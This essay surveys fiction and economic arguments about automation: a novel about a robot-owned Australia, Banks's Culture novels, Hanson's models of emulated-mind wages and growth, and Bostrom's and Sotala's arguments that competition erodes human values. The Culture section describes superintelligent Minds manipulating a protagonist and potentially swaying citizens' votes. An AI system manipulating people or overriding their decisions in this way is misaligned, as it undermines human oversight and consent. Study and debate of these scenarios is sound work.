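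Jacob, the narrator, gets out because his father once bought two shares in a company that builds a different society in Australia. The company sold a billion shares at $1,000 each and used the money to buy land, mines and robot factories. Each resident receives an equal weekly allowance of whatever the robots make. Nobody has to work, but the residents stay busy. Some invent things, some do scientific research, and some spend time with their children. Jacob joins a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where he grows his own food, makes clay pots that no one needs, and is happier than he has ever been.

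The philosopher Karl Widerquist, in a review of the book, called it essentially a thought experiment and read it as a case for basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The thought experiment is quite well designed, since both countries have capable robots and differ mainly in who owns them. Jacob's escape also depends on ownership, because a neighbour whose father had not spent $1,000 on a share would have had to stay unless someone gave him one.

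Equal shares give residents of Australia an income, but their safety also depends on the machines continuing to behave well. Residents accept that computers log their movements, and nearly all of them have an implant that connects their brains to a network. When Jacob asks what would stop somebody from using the network to turn them all into zombies, his friend replies that the system has a strict moral code and would reject such an instruction.

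### Free or kept in the Culture

Iain M. Banks made the fullest fictional case that people could live well without having to work. His novels about the Culture, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, describe a spacefaring civilisation with no money or poverty. Enormously intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds. Its people travel, study, hold parties and change sex when they feel like it. They are also free to take serious risks, such as rafting on lava, which Williamson's humanoids would forbid.

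Banks had some of his memorable characters argue against life in the Culture. In *Look to Windward* (2000), Ziller, a composer from another civilisation, says that people in the Culture have removed every real danger and now have to invent false ones because their lives are so hollow. His complaint is only about purpose, and readers can resist it because plenty of people with demanding jobs also climb mountains at the weekend, and hardly anyone thinks their lives are hollow.

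Horza, who fights against the Culture in *Consider Phlebas*, complains to one of its agents that her people are ruled by their machines. Boucher and McAvan (2026) argue in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that the Culture novels are deliberately ambivalent but still make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf. They point to *The Player of Games* (1988), whose main character is free to spend his life on games until machines manipulate him into entering a foreign empire's sacred contest so that his success will help to destroy the empire.

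They also quote a 1994 essay in which Banks gave humans a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He was describing their position on starships, which can fly without a crew, so the phrase is weaker evidence about the whole society than it first appears. The same essay describes government by referendum, in which any citizen can propose a vote. People can also leave the society, and one large group did so to protest a war.

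A well-fed cat with a cat flap can also leave, and usually comes back, but it has no say in whether the family moves house. Banks's humans vote on such questions, but they could not enforce the result against the Minds, and a machine that talks to every citizen each day could probably influence how they vote. Their freedom therefore depends on the Minds choosing to respect their decisions. In Banks's account the Minds do so, apart from some secret work abroad, so the Culture is the closest of these stories to a test of lost purpose alone.

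Banks also gave the Minds no reason to cut back on looking after people. Energy and materials are so plentiful that supporting a human uses almost none of a Mind's resources, and no rival Mind could overtake it by neglecting humans.

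## Hanson's economics of emulated minds, 1994 to 2001

Hanson asked what would happen if people could copy minds and each copy, unlike the machines in Banks's Culture, had to earn its living and pay for its own hardware. The bioethicist James Hughes attacked his answer in a book, and the two debated it by email in 2006. Hanson recalled in that debate that he began the work over Christmas 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate study in economics. It became his 1994 essay on uploads. Four years later he wrote a mathematical model of growth and wages that also covered designed AI. In both works wages fall a long way while total wealth rises, so what happens to people depends mostly on what they own.

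### Why emulations might come before designed AI

After nine years in AI research, Hanson had the impression that designing an intelligent system might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, though he admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. If he was right, computers as powerful as a brain could exist well before anyone knew how to program them to think, and until then copying a brain might be the easier way to get intelligent software.

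If emulations arrive before anyone can build human-level AI, human skill is still scarce, and most wealth consists of people's ability to work. The first emulation that can do skilled work can charge roughly what a skilled person charges, so investors have a strong reason to pay for more emulations. Hanson expected a sharp transition to begin when that investment started.

Emulations might also have very low living costs. Hanson calculated that one with a body about 7 millimetres tall could move and think some 260 times as fast as a person while using about 16 watts. He thought billions of them could live and work in a single high-rise, given enough power and cooling. A billion would draw 16 gigawatts, about as much as sixteen large nuclear reactors produce.

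### The copying rule that sets wages

Hanson's main example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with none of these. Hanson thought that if she did not care whether the world contained more people like her, she might plausibly agree, provided a contract lawyer's wage would cover the copy's minimum standard of living and the loan repayments for its brain and body.

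If she does care, she may like having copies around, which lowers her minimum, or dislike the extra competition, which raises it. Either way, she keeps agreeing to new copies until wages fall to the lowest expected income at which she will accept another. Each copy is a trained lawyer from its first day, so only money, factory capacity and the time a trade needs to absorb newcomers slow the copying.

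Most people's preferences about being copied have little effect on wages. Suppose 1,000 lawyers have uploaded and earn $100,000 a year, and 997 of them refuse to be copied for less than $60,000. The other three would accept $20,000, $15,000 and $12,000. Copies of these three keep entering the trade after everyone else has stopped, driving the wage down to $15,000 or less. There are then far more lawyers than before, most of them copies of one person, and the 997 may have lost their jobs.

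Hanson assumed there would be too many willing emulations for them to conspire to keep wages high. In the example, the cheapest lawyer's copies could agree to stop copying when the wage was just under $15,000, because no rival would undercut them. Hanson expected some families of copies to centralise their decisions for such reasons. Such a cartel would hold the wage a little above the cheapest lawyer's minimum, but could not restore the old wage while a rival was willing to work for less.

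Hanson thought janitors would be safe from replacement for longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack ordinary bodies. A million copies of one person might also think too much alike for creative work. But lenders could pay for a copy to learn a new trade, then recover the cost by copying the trained worker, much as a software company spends heavily on the first copy of a program and little on the rest. Wages would stop falling when no capable emulation wanted more copies at the going rate, or when a lower income would reduce a worker's output so much that the worker could not earn even that income.

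Designed AI systems now do some skilled work and nobody has yet emulated a human brain, which counts against the essay as a forecast. But its copying rule applies to any trained worker that someone can copy cheaply. A designed system with no wants of its own needs only hardware and electricity, so its owner could keep adding copies even after Hanson's most willing lawyer had refused to add more.

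### Lenders and the most willing workers

The rule depends on a few people accepting very low pay, and lenders have a reason to look for them. Suppose the wage in some trade has fallen to $15,000 a year. A copy who needs $14,000 to find life worth living can repay $1,000 a year, while one who needs $9,000 can repay $6,000, so a lender will back the second. Hanson expected investors to seek out "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay their loans.

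Investors could also choose among existing copies, whose values would diverge as their experiences did. Hanson thought a member of a million-copy family might try especially hard to differ from the rest. He noted that someone could use drugs or even torture to change a copy's values, restoring the original and trying again if the attempt failed. He did not recommend this, and he suspected ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

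Hanson thought the copies themselves would not see falling income per copy as bad. They would prefer many poorer copies to a single rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children, and each would remember having agreed. This defence is reasonable when the person agreeing is typical, but weaker once lenders have searched the population for people who will agree to almost anything, because such people's consent reveals little about whether the life is a good one.

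### How people who decline to be copied could still gain

Hanson argued that almost everyone could be better off, because the total value of all assets would rise even as the value of ordinary people's labour fell. But most people's largest asset is their ability to work, so he advised them to diversify. He thought new financial institutions could make this easier by letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund.

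Human investors would own shares in firms that lent to emulations, and would receive some of the emulations' wages through loan repayments. The law would have to let lenders protect themselves, perhaps by refusing credit to every copy of a person if one copy had deliberately defaulted. If most people held a similar mix of assets, and repayments took a large enough part of emulation wages, people would gain more from their investments than they lost in wages.

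People who did not want to be copied in large numbers could then live comfortably. Hanson wrote that their descendants would be "a rich but marginalized lineage", with a shrinking share of the world's wealth and population.

Hanson knew the plan could fail, because tax laws encouraged people to put too much of their money into a house, and some people would choose not to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake. If politicians had to act, he preferred a tax on emulations and copies to a ban, with the proceeds going to whoever would otherwise lose. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than with no tax, but faster than without emulations. He acknowledged in a note that if each copy counted as one person, the tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

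Hanson also opposed political efforts to delay emulation. He thought computers would keep improving during a delay, so the first emulations would be faster and cheaper to copy. This would give them a greater advantage over latecomers and increase inequality.

The proposal to sell future wages protects only people who sell before most others see the need. Once investors expect emulations to arrive, they will pay very little for a share of a young person's future earnings. Even before then, people with poor job prospects have little to sell. In the 2006 debate, Hughes objected that he owned mutual funds himself but still felt that unaccountable elites controlled his political institutions, and he did not think owning shares would solve this. He wanted a basic income guarantee, financed by taxing the rich, whether human or upload.

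### A growth model with machine workers

On 30 September 1998, Hanson told the Extropians, a mailing list of futurists, that he had finally done a formal analysis of uploads and AIs (Hanson 1998, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*). He later changed "Assuming" to "Given" in the title, and bibliographies list the paper as Hanson (2001), *Economic growth given machine intelligence*. He recalled in 2006 that economists showed little interest, and he turned to other research after receiving advice that the subject would hurt his career.

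The simplest version in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adapts a standard model of economic growth:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U

The symbols have these meanings:

- Y is the rate at which the economy produces things.
- A is the general level of technology.
- L is labour, made up of human labour H and the labour U of machines intelligent enough to replace people.
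- M is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them.
- K is all other capital, including factories, roads and people's education.
- α, β and γ are the strength of output's response to each input. If α is 0.25, one per cent more labour raises output by about a quarter of one per cent.

Hanson assumed that α, β and γ add up to less than one, so output less than doubles when every input doubles. He also assumed that people can spend output on consumption or on more capital of any kind, and that the price of computers, P, falls steadily.

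Ordinary computers (M) complement labour and machine workers (U) substitute for it, which is how machines can raise wages for decades and then lower them.

### Why wages follow the price of computers

While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, because people do the same work for less. U is then zero and the wage is α times output per person, so wages rise with output per person. Hanson thought this described the world so far.

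Eventually machine workers become cheap enough to compete. An investor who buys a computer has to earn interest on the money and also make up for the computer's loss of value, since a better one will soon cost less. In Hanson's model the computer must therefore earn

(I + p) × P

each year, where I is the interest rate and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. If prices halve every two years, p is about 35 per cent. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a machine worker that costs $100,000 must earn about $40,000 a year. Two years later an equally capable machine costs $50,000 and has to earn only $20,000. Investors go on adding machine workers until an extra one earns no more than this.

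A person who does the same work as the machine can't charge more than the machine earns. If the interest rate is steady, human wages therefore halve every two years, along with the price of computers. In the model, wages can fall below what a human needs to live on.

### From 4.3 to 45 per cent a year

The model also gives a formula for the growth of output:

growth = (a + s × n + c × p) / (1 − β − c)

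Here a is the growth rate of general technology and n is the growth rate of the human population. The weight on labour that only people can supply is s, and the weight on everything that computers supply is c. Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with population growing by 1.5 per cent a year, technology growing by 1 per cent a year, and computer prices halving every two years.

Before machine workers arrive, s is 0.25 and c is 0.02:

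(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 4.3%

Afterwards computers can supply all labour, so s falls to zero and c rises to 0.27:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 45%

In Hanson's model, output doubles every 16 years before machines can serve as workers and every 18 months afterwards. One reason is that the rapid improvement in computers then affects 27 per cent of production instead of 2 per cent. The other is that the economy can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output, whereas before it had to wait for people to have children.

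The exact figure is sensitive to the model's parameters. When Hanson raised α, β and γ by a fifth, and lowered technology growth to keep the old growth rate about the same, the new doubling time fell below six months. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites Hanson among the first to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow, and gives his result as growth of about 40 per cent, roughly the rate at which computing improves. Hanson also mentioned a separate projection from historical trends, in which the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, with large uncertainty. World output had not sped up in this way by then.

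Hanson did not carry the example forward, but his rates make it possible to do so. After ten years of the faster growth, computer prices have halved five times, so wages are about 1/32 of what they were, while output is about 90 times as large. Someone who earned $40,000 a year and owned nothing would now earn $1,250, while someone whose income came from a fixed share of the world's capital would receive about 90 times as much as before. The two could have been equally well off at the start, and the difference between them would have nothing to do with how hard either worked or how well the machines obeyed.

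### When wages would not collapse

Hanson also considered a variation in which the owners of capital insist on some services from real people, perhaps because being served by a human carries status. If such services keep a weight of 0.05, growth is slower and output doubles every 27 months. Human wages then rise with output per person again, by about 30 per cent a year with Hanson's numbers. A sudden drop in labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.05 would first cut wages by four-fifths, but at that rate they would recover in less than six years.

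A small preference for being served by humans completely changes the outcome for workers. The preference has to be for biological humans, because an emulated waiter with a convincing body might satisfy a customer who only wants good company. Wages would also depend on the preferences of whoever owned the capital. If emulations came to own most of it, they might not care whether a human served them.

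In a more realistic version of the model, computers take over one job after another. Hanson ranked jobs by how much better people are at them than computers are. In the job at the borderline between human and computer work, one person does the work of several machines, and the human wage is the machine wage multiplied by that number. The number rises as computers take over harder jobs, so human wages can rise even while machine wages fall.

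Whether wages keep rising depends on the hardest jobs. Suppose no job makes a person worth more than fifty machines. When a machine earns $1,000 a year, a person can earn at most $50,000. Two years later, when a machine earns half as much, the limit is $25,000. If the human advantage instead grows without limit, and quickly enough, as jobs get harder, wages could keep rising. Two centuries of mostly rising wages do not settle which is true, because Hanson's model produces a long rise in both cases. Computers could also take over jobs quickly. In one of his examples, they go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to 75 per cent in four years, with the human advantage only three times as large at the upper end as at the lower.

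Later economists do not all agree that wages must fall. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) concluded that wages may rise or fall under full automation, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo tied wages to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work, much as Hanson had. Labour's share of income goes to zero in his model too, but average wages end up higher than they were before the machines.

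The two models differ in how much an extra computer adds to output. In Restrepo's, output eventually rises in proportion to computing power, so each unit of computing keeps its value, as does the human work it could replace. In Hanson's, machine workers also need factories and other capital that do not become cheaper as fast, and returns diminish overall, so each machine worker adds less as they become cheap and numerous. Restrepo and Hanson both expect most income to go to the owners of capital, but they disagree about whether a person who owns nothing could still live on a wage.

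### Who would own the capital

Members of the mailing list immediately questioned Hanson about ownership. Joe Jenkins asked why he had assumed that the machines were slaves. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, replied that he had not, and that his results were the same either way. Whoever pays for a machine worker has to recover the money from its earnings. A free emulation can repay a loan, or an owner can collect the earnings directly. Human workers face the same competition in both cases, so the fall in wages does not depend on whether the machines are obedient property or independent people.

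Another member, Mike Lorrey, argued that if the machines were unpaid, humanity would become a kind of aristocracy. Hanson said this was perhaps true and did not contradict his paper. When Lorrey accused him of predicting poverty for everyone, Hanson answered that his results were consistent with humans receiving all the world's consumption, or only as much per head as the machines.

After ten years at Hanson's rates, the number of workers, human and machine, would be about 2,900 times as large. People would consume about 1/32 as much as before if they received only an equal share per head, and nearly 80 times as much if they received everything. The model gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other, because how output is divided depends on property and law, which Hanson left out.

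Hanson said that people could grow rich if they kept a fixed fraction of capital, which would take a great deal of saving. The economy in his model doubles every 18 months, so a retiree who spent all her investment returns would see her share of the world's capital halve in that time. Her income would stay the same in absolute terms, and she would not be poor unless the price of something she needed rose. Hanson's equation has no separate term for land, so it can't be used to test Moravec's fear that competing machines would bid up prices beyond what people could pay.

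A fixed fraction also fits poorly with the 1994 essay. In that essay, Hanson expected competition to favour emulations that earned the highest long-term return on their investments, and he told everyone else to expect a declining fraction of wealth. Their descendants could still become richer if their share fell slowly enough, but he gave no reason to think that people who valued leisure would keep up with emulations selected for saving and investing.

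### Technology that improves by itself

Hanson assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, however fast the economy grows. When Doug Bailey, another list member, suggested a model in which growth speeds up technological progress, Hanson explained that such models produce larger changes in growth more easily, and that he wanted to avoid being accused of cooking his results.

In one version of the paper's model, people get better at making things as they make more of them, and a tiny amount of automation greatly speeds up growth. Lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible, and the growth rate keeps rising. In the fixed-rate model, the doubling time would have fallen only to 14 years. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise found that standard models in which research drives growth generally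 predict accelerating growth once AI can replace human workers.

Hanson's estimate was therefore conservative about the effects of growth on technology, but less so in assuming that firms can produce any amount of capital instantly and that it never wears out. His result also depends on the price of computers continuing to fall quickly. If the price halved every five years instead of every two, the same formula would give growth of about 21 per cent a year, and wages would fall to a quarter of their starting level in ten years rather than to 1/32. Workers would then have more time to acquire other income.

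### An economy without politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied the day after Hanson announced the paper. In *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 1998), he objected that growth this fast would wreck national economies and probably end in wars that killed a significant fraction of mankind. He pointed to an argument that full automation of military production would push each rival state to start an arms build-up before the other did.

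Hanson replied that technology was changing much faster than a thousand years earlier and that it was not clear wars had become worse. He added that he had predicted growth, wages and population, and that a prediction of war did not contradict any of these. He was right that it leaves his reasoning about wages intact, but it weakens his reassurance to people who live on investments. Their income depends on courts, banks and governments continuing to recognise their claims, and a war could destroy these institutions along with the factories. Hanson's reasons for thinking that emulations would respect human property do not remove this danger, since other people could start the war.

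Hanson defended leaving out politics as a first step, saying that economists begin with the simplest case, usually one with little regulation, and then ask what various laws would change. Hughes wanted the laws considered from the start. He pointed out that wages depend on minimum-wage and safety laws as well as on the number of workers, and suggested requiring emulations to spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on themselves. He was also willing to limit copying, because he thought potential people have no right to exist. Hanson disagreed, since he thought it good to create lives worth living, and a law that greatly raised emulation wages would prevent most of those lives.

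Hanson also doubted that anyone could enforce a legal wage for emulations. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an emulation and the legal wage is $100. An emulated businessman who needs 10,000 workers can pay $1 million a year, or he can secretly make 10,000 copies of himself, who will not complain, for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, and no country could be allowed to opt out. Hughes accepted that this would require global governance. Hanson found it hard to imagine that regulation could raise emulation wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

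The same example is a problem for the tax on copies that Hanson had proposed in 1994, because a hidden copy pays no tax. A government could probably charge only a small amount for each copy before hiding became worthwhile, but a small amount might be enough. If there were 10,000 emulations for every human, a tax of $1 a year on each emulation would raise $10,000 a year for every human.

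## The argument that competition selects against what people value, 1998 to 2013

Hanson's emulations competed under some kind of law, even if it was hard to enforce. Three months before he announced his growth model, he described a lawless competition among colonists spreading from star to star. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) offers an explanation for why astronomers see so much starlight and matter that seems unused. The explanation rests on a selection argument that agents who spend the least on anything but growth will come to hold most resources, whatever anyone wanted. Bostrom soon applied similar reasoning to human minds and their copies, and drew a much darker conclusion.

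### Colonists who keep nothing back

In Hanson's model, a ship he called a seed lands at a star or another "oasis" and starts a colony. The colony grows, then uses its resources to launch more seeds. Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony decides for itself, and that an unclaimed oasis belongs to whoever lands first. Eventually, the front of the expansion will consist of the descendants of those who moved fastest, because everyone else will be behind them.

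The number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources available for seeds, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number that must set out for one to arrive. Suppose a colony waits until it can afford 1,000 seeds and sends them to nearby stars, and one in a hundred arrives. It founds ten colonies. A neighbouring colony leaves sooner, when it can afford only 500, and aims so far away that one in 500 arrives. It founds just one colony. But if its descendants do the same, their line moves outward faster, and the larger family reaches the frontier to find the good stars taken.

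Any colony at the front that expected more than one successor could trade the surplus for extra speed. Hanson therefore concluded that G equals one at a stable front, meaning that on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives. Colonists grow enormously at each oasis but lose nearly all of that growth on the way to the next.

Hanson expected colonists who fell behind the front to keep their ancestors' priorities and hurry to catch up instead of settling down. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. This would explain the unused starlight, since large projects to collect it might take too long to be worthwhile. He was trying to explain what astronomers observe, and he did not ask whether the colonists' lives would be worth living.

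The argument depends heavily on the lack of property rights. In March 1998 Wei Dai, a member of the same mailing list, suggested that colonists could police their neighbours. Hanson answered that laws could only slow colonisation down, so the resources needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. He called such people "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before the legal date. Dai also wondered whether the pressure would apply only at the borders between regions and leave the interiors fairly undisturbed. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

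### Bostrom's slow disaster

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, surveyed disasters that would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. One of the gradual disasters, which he called whimpers, was that evolution would erode people's core values, and he cited Hanson's colonisation race as a related case. This erosion might take a very long time, but Bostrom thought it already mattered for policy, because such a competition could be impossible to stop once it had begun.

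An appendix sets out the reasoning in eleven steps, which he offered as a "suggestive narrative", not a proof. It centres on hobbyists, who spend some of their resources on things that earn them nothing and who fall behind if they grow more slowly than everyone else. Play evolved in humans and other primates, presumably because it was useful to them, but it may not be useful to minds that live in different conditions. The change could also be quick, because an upload that foresaw which of its habits would hold it back could delete them in advance, whereas animals with such habits have to die out over generations.

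Bostrom developed this into *The Future of Human Evolution*, drafted in 2001 and published in 2004. He began by arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimistic philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide*, that people can trust evolution to go on producing good things because it has already produced minds, language and science. Bostrom answered that observers would see a long record of progress even if they had been extremely lucky. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, everyone able to ask the question would still be living on one of the others. And even if the rise of intelligence had been nearly inevitable, what helped an animal survive in the past might not help a mind compete in the future.

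### Mindless outsourcers and tireless workers

Bostrom illustrated this with two scenarios. In the first, people upload their minds and make many copies, and researchers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different people. An upload then doesn't need to be good at arithmetic, because it can buy time on a specialised module when it does its accounts. It can hire another module to put its thoughts into words, and a third to examine its goals and manage its assets accordingly. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, which gives uploads a reason to standardise the parts of their minds they keep. More efficient uploads gradually replace those that insist on doing everything themselves.

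Although each purchase makes sense to the buyer and each module does its job, the result may be a collection of efficient services in which nobody experiences anything. Bostrom compared such a system to a multinational corporation. Most people do not think a corporation can feel pain, apart from the people in it, however complex and capable it is. If software replaced those people one department at a time, and then the shareholders, the corporation could keep operating and buying its competitors even though nobody was left to enjoy the profits.

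A sensible upload might stop before it outsourced the part of itself that enjoys things, and perhaps most would. The argument requires only that a few continue, through carelessness or indifference, and that they then earn more and make more copies of themselves than the rest. The efficiency of splitting minds into modules is more open to doubt. Bostrom conceded that a mathematics module might have to fit so closely with the language and executive modules that the best bundle would be about as large as a human mind. He also noted that economists have long studied a similar question about firms, which often do a job themselves because dealing with outsiders adds costs. He claimed only that nobody has a good reason to be confident that human-like minds will stay competitive.

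In the second scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggested that the fittest way of life might be endless drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure", with no time for jokes, love, art, sport or friendship. This future needs less exotic technology than the first, and Hanson's lenders would push towards it. If two copies are equally skilled and one takes Sundays off, the other repays its loan sooner. However, rest may improve a copy's work, in which case competition would preserve only as much rest and play as made up for the working time lost.

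### Why present leisure is weak evidence

Bostrom thought it was only temporary that rich countries could prosper while their people took holidays, wrote poems and had small families. Hardly any men donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, as they would if they wanted as many descendants as possible. Human desires evolved before reliable contraception and have not adapted to it, a mismatch he called an evolutionary disequilibrium. If technology and society stayed the same for long enough, he expected people to evolve a direct wish for many children, or a dislike of birth control. Culture could have the same effect sooner. For example, the Hutterites, a Christian group who oppose birth control, averaged nine children per woman.

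Slow human reproduction sustains this disequilibrium, and copying uploads would end it. Bostrom shared this Malthusian reasoning with Hanson and added that even colonising space in every direction at the speed of light would not increase resources exponentially, so a population of uploads, which could grow exponentially, could eventually outgrow them. He also argued that a government that guaranteed every upload an income but let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt, even if its economy grew extremely fast.

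However, some apparently useless behaviour is much older than contraception. People danced and joked in the Pleistocene, and biologists explain much of this behaviour as costly signalling. A peacock's tail attracts peahens because an unhealthy bird could not spare the resources to grow one. If future minds also need to impress one another, art and play might survive as signals.

Bostrom doubted that extravagant display would preserve what people value. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads that reproduce by copying do not need to do. Minds could also prove their qualities in simpler ways. A bank considering a loan looks at the applicant's accounts and ignores his expensive watch, and an auditor might one day be able to inspect a mind directly. Extravagant display also need not be good for anyone. At potlatch ceremonies, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs in north-west America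 competed for status by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth. Any display that survived might also have little beauty, more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

The point about auditors is the most damaging, because it applies whenever someone shows off to win trust or work. It is weaker when people are paying for the performance itself. A comedian's audience pays to laugh and would get nothing from a certificate that she is funny. But she can make a living only if there are still people with money who enjoy jokes, which is in doubt.

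### Dying out and falling behind

Bostrom distinguished two ways in which eudaemonic agents, those who keep consciousness and hobbies, could lose the competition. They could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero. He considered the second a disaster too, because growth-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported good lives. This judgement depends on how much one cares about lives that never begin. Someone who cares only about people who already exist might be content for them to live comfortably while others own most of the universe.

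An illustrative calculation shows how the second kind of loss works. Suppose that growth-maximisers start with 1 per cent of all wealth, and that their wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. After t years, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's is

(1/99) × e^(0.01 × t)

They hold half of all wealth when this ratio reaches one, which takes ln(99)/0.01 years, or about 460. If the gap is ten percentage points, it takes 46 years. In either case, they hold 99 per cent after the same time again. If they begin with a millionth of all wealth, they still reach half, but with a one-point gap it takes about 1,380 years. That is three times as long, for a starting share 10,000 times smaller.

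Nobody has to become poor in the meantime. If everyone else's wealth grows by 2 per cent a year, they will be about 10,000 times richer by the time their share has fallen to half. They would be in danger only if others stole their wealth or, as Moravec feared, bid up prices.

The figures are invented, but the calculation makes it easier to see what the argument requires.

- Variation: some agents must care less than others about anything except growth. Bostrom thought this was safe to assume, because some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could and happily give up leisure to do it.
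- Inheritance: their copies or successors must have much the same priorities. If a miser's heirs are usually spendthrifts, the misers' share does not build up.
- A lasting gap in growth: after twenty years at one extra point a year, 1 per cent of wealth has become only 1.2 per cent.
- No coordination: nobody restrains the growth-maximisers or shares out their gains.

The argument fails if any one of these is missing. None of them involves a machine that disobeys its owner.

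### Why a free market might not protect what people value

Bostrom thought it hopeless to try to stop growth-maximisers from arising. Uploads could check every copy for errors, so random mutation would hardly matter. But minds also change as they learn, gain new abilities and influence one another, and a society that prevented all such change would have to forbid experiments. Bostrom thought such a static world would be bad in itself. Preventing change would also come too late, since some people already have the wrong priorities, and he saw no ethical way to remove them.

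People who value leisure can spend their own money on it, and governments do not usually tax investment to encourage fun, so perhaps no one needs to intervene. Bostrom gave three reasons why private spending might not be enough.

Growth-maximisers who became very powerful could rob everyone else in a coup, steal a little at a time, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expected them to lose on balance because they were less productive. Even perfect protection of existing property would leave unclaimed resources in space to whoever got there first.

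Values may also drift. If one in a thousand hobbyists turns into a growth-maximiser each year and nobody turns back, only about 37 per cent of the original hobbyists are left after a thousand years, even if both groups grow equally fast. As a partial safeguard, Bostrom suggested that an upload could copy itself before making any alterations and give the copy the power to undo changes that the original would not have approved.

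Finally, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people might all want conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference and spends the money on something else. The beings disappear, although each person would have preferred an arrangement in which everyone paid a share. This problem is the most troubling of the three for a world of obedient machines, because it can arise without theft or a change in values.

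Bostrom did not think eudaemonic agents would necessarily lose if the competition turned violent. Intelligent agents, unlike plants, can form alliances, and a war would probably not set all the eudaemonic agents against all the growth-maximisers. If minds could prove their permanent commitment to a coalition, some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning one and be safe for good. He regarded this as a wasteful and dangerous route to a settlement that people could reach more directly.

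### Taxes, rivals and the singleton

The settlement he had in mind would change which traits succeed. He preferred taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds to banning outsourcing, because a ban would lose its benefits. Under a tax, firms would still outsource the tasks where it helped most. He also did not want to eliminate growth-maximisers, since property-owning robots without feelings might even benefit everyone else by increasing total resources.

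In the example above, one could freeze everyone's share by taxing the growth-maximisers' wealth each year and giving the money to the others. The necessary rate is the growth gap multiplied by the others' share of wealth. It is 0.99 per cent when the growth-maximisers hold 1 per cent of all wealth, 0.5 per cent when they hold half, and 0.01 per cent when they hold 99 per cent. The rate falls as the growth-maximisers' share rises because a small fraction of their wealth becomes large relative to everyone else's. By then, though, the people who need the tax may have too little power to get it enacted.

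If one country taxes growth to support its hobbyists and a rival does not, the first may grow more slowly, and selection would then favour the rival. Countries that foresaw this might cut their support for hobbyists before anyone overtook them. Bostrom concluded that selection would reappear at each higher level until a singleton had no outside competitors. Hanson (2008) likewise thought that the behaviour of our descendants in space would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. Bostrom restated the argument in his 2014 book, and later writers applied similar reasoning to present-day institutions.

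The claim that only a singleton could control evolution is less demanding than it sounds, because Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that even a stable alliance of leading powers would qualify. The claim also assumes that falling behind is dangerous, but a rich country that grows more slowly than its neighbours can keep supporting its orchestras as long as those neighbours leave it alone.

Bostrom warned that a singleton might increase other risks, in particular that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. His 2002 survey had listed a repressive world regime among the existential disasters. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he argued that in the past, if one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others went on developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no neighbours to do this, and new surveillance technology might protect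 it from revolt. Having no rivals would let it protect art and play, but would also leave no one outside to correct its mistakes. Hanson took a similar view in *On Evolved Values* (2021). He saw no way to preserve present values except a strong civilisation-wide government that nearly stopped evolution, and he thought that such a civilisation might slowly rot.

Bostrom did not claim to know that the bad outcomes were the default, and he left open which policies people should support now, treating that as a separate question.

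### Sotala and the shrinking virus

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, restated the argument more bleakly, starting from a laboratory experiment. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA into a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the transfer many times. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat, so strands that lost the instructions for one copied themselves faster and replaced the others. By Sotala's figures, the RNA shrank from 4,500 units to 220 in 74 generations.

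Sotala thought that people have kept their stories, friendships and separate identities partly because they cannot get rid of them. Technology might let them merge their minds, rewrite their desires, outsource their thinking or copy only the best workers. Each would let people discard a part of human nature, and those who discarded the most would come to dominate. He similarly argued that even if some developers built AI that protected people, AI without that burden might defeat it. He expected every attempt at a singleton to fail and humanity to vanish eventually, possibly within his lifetime.

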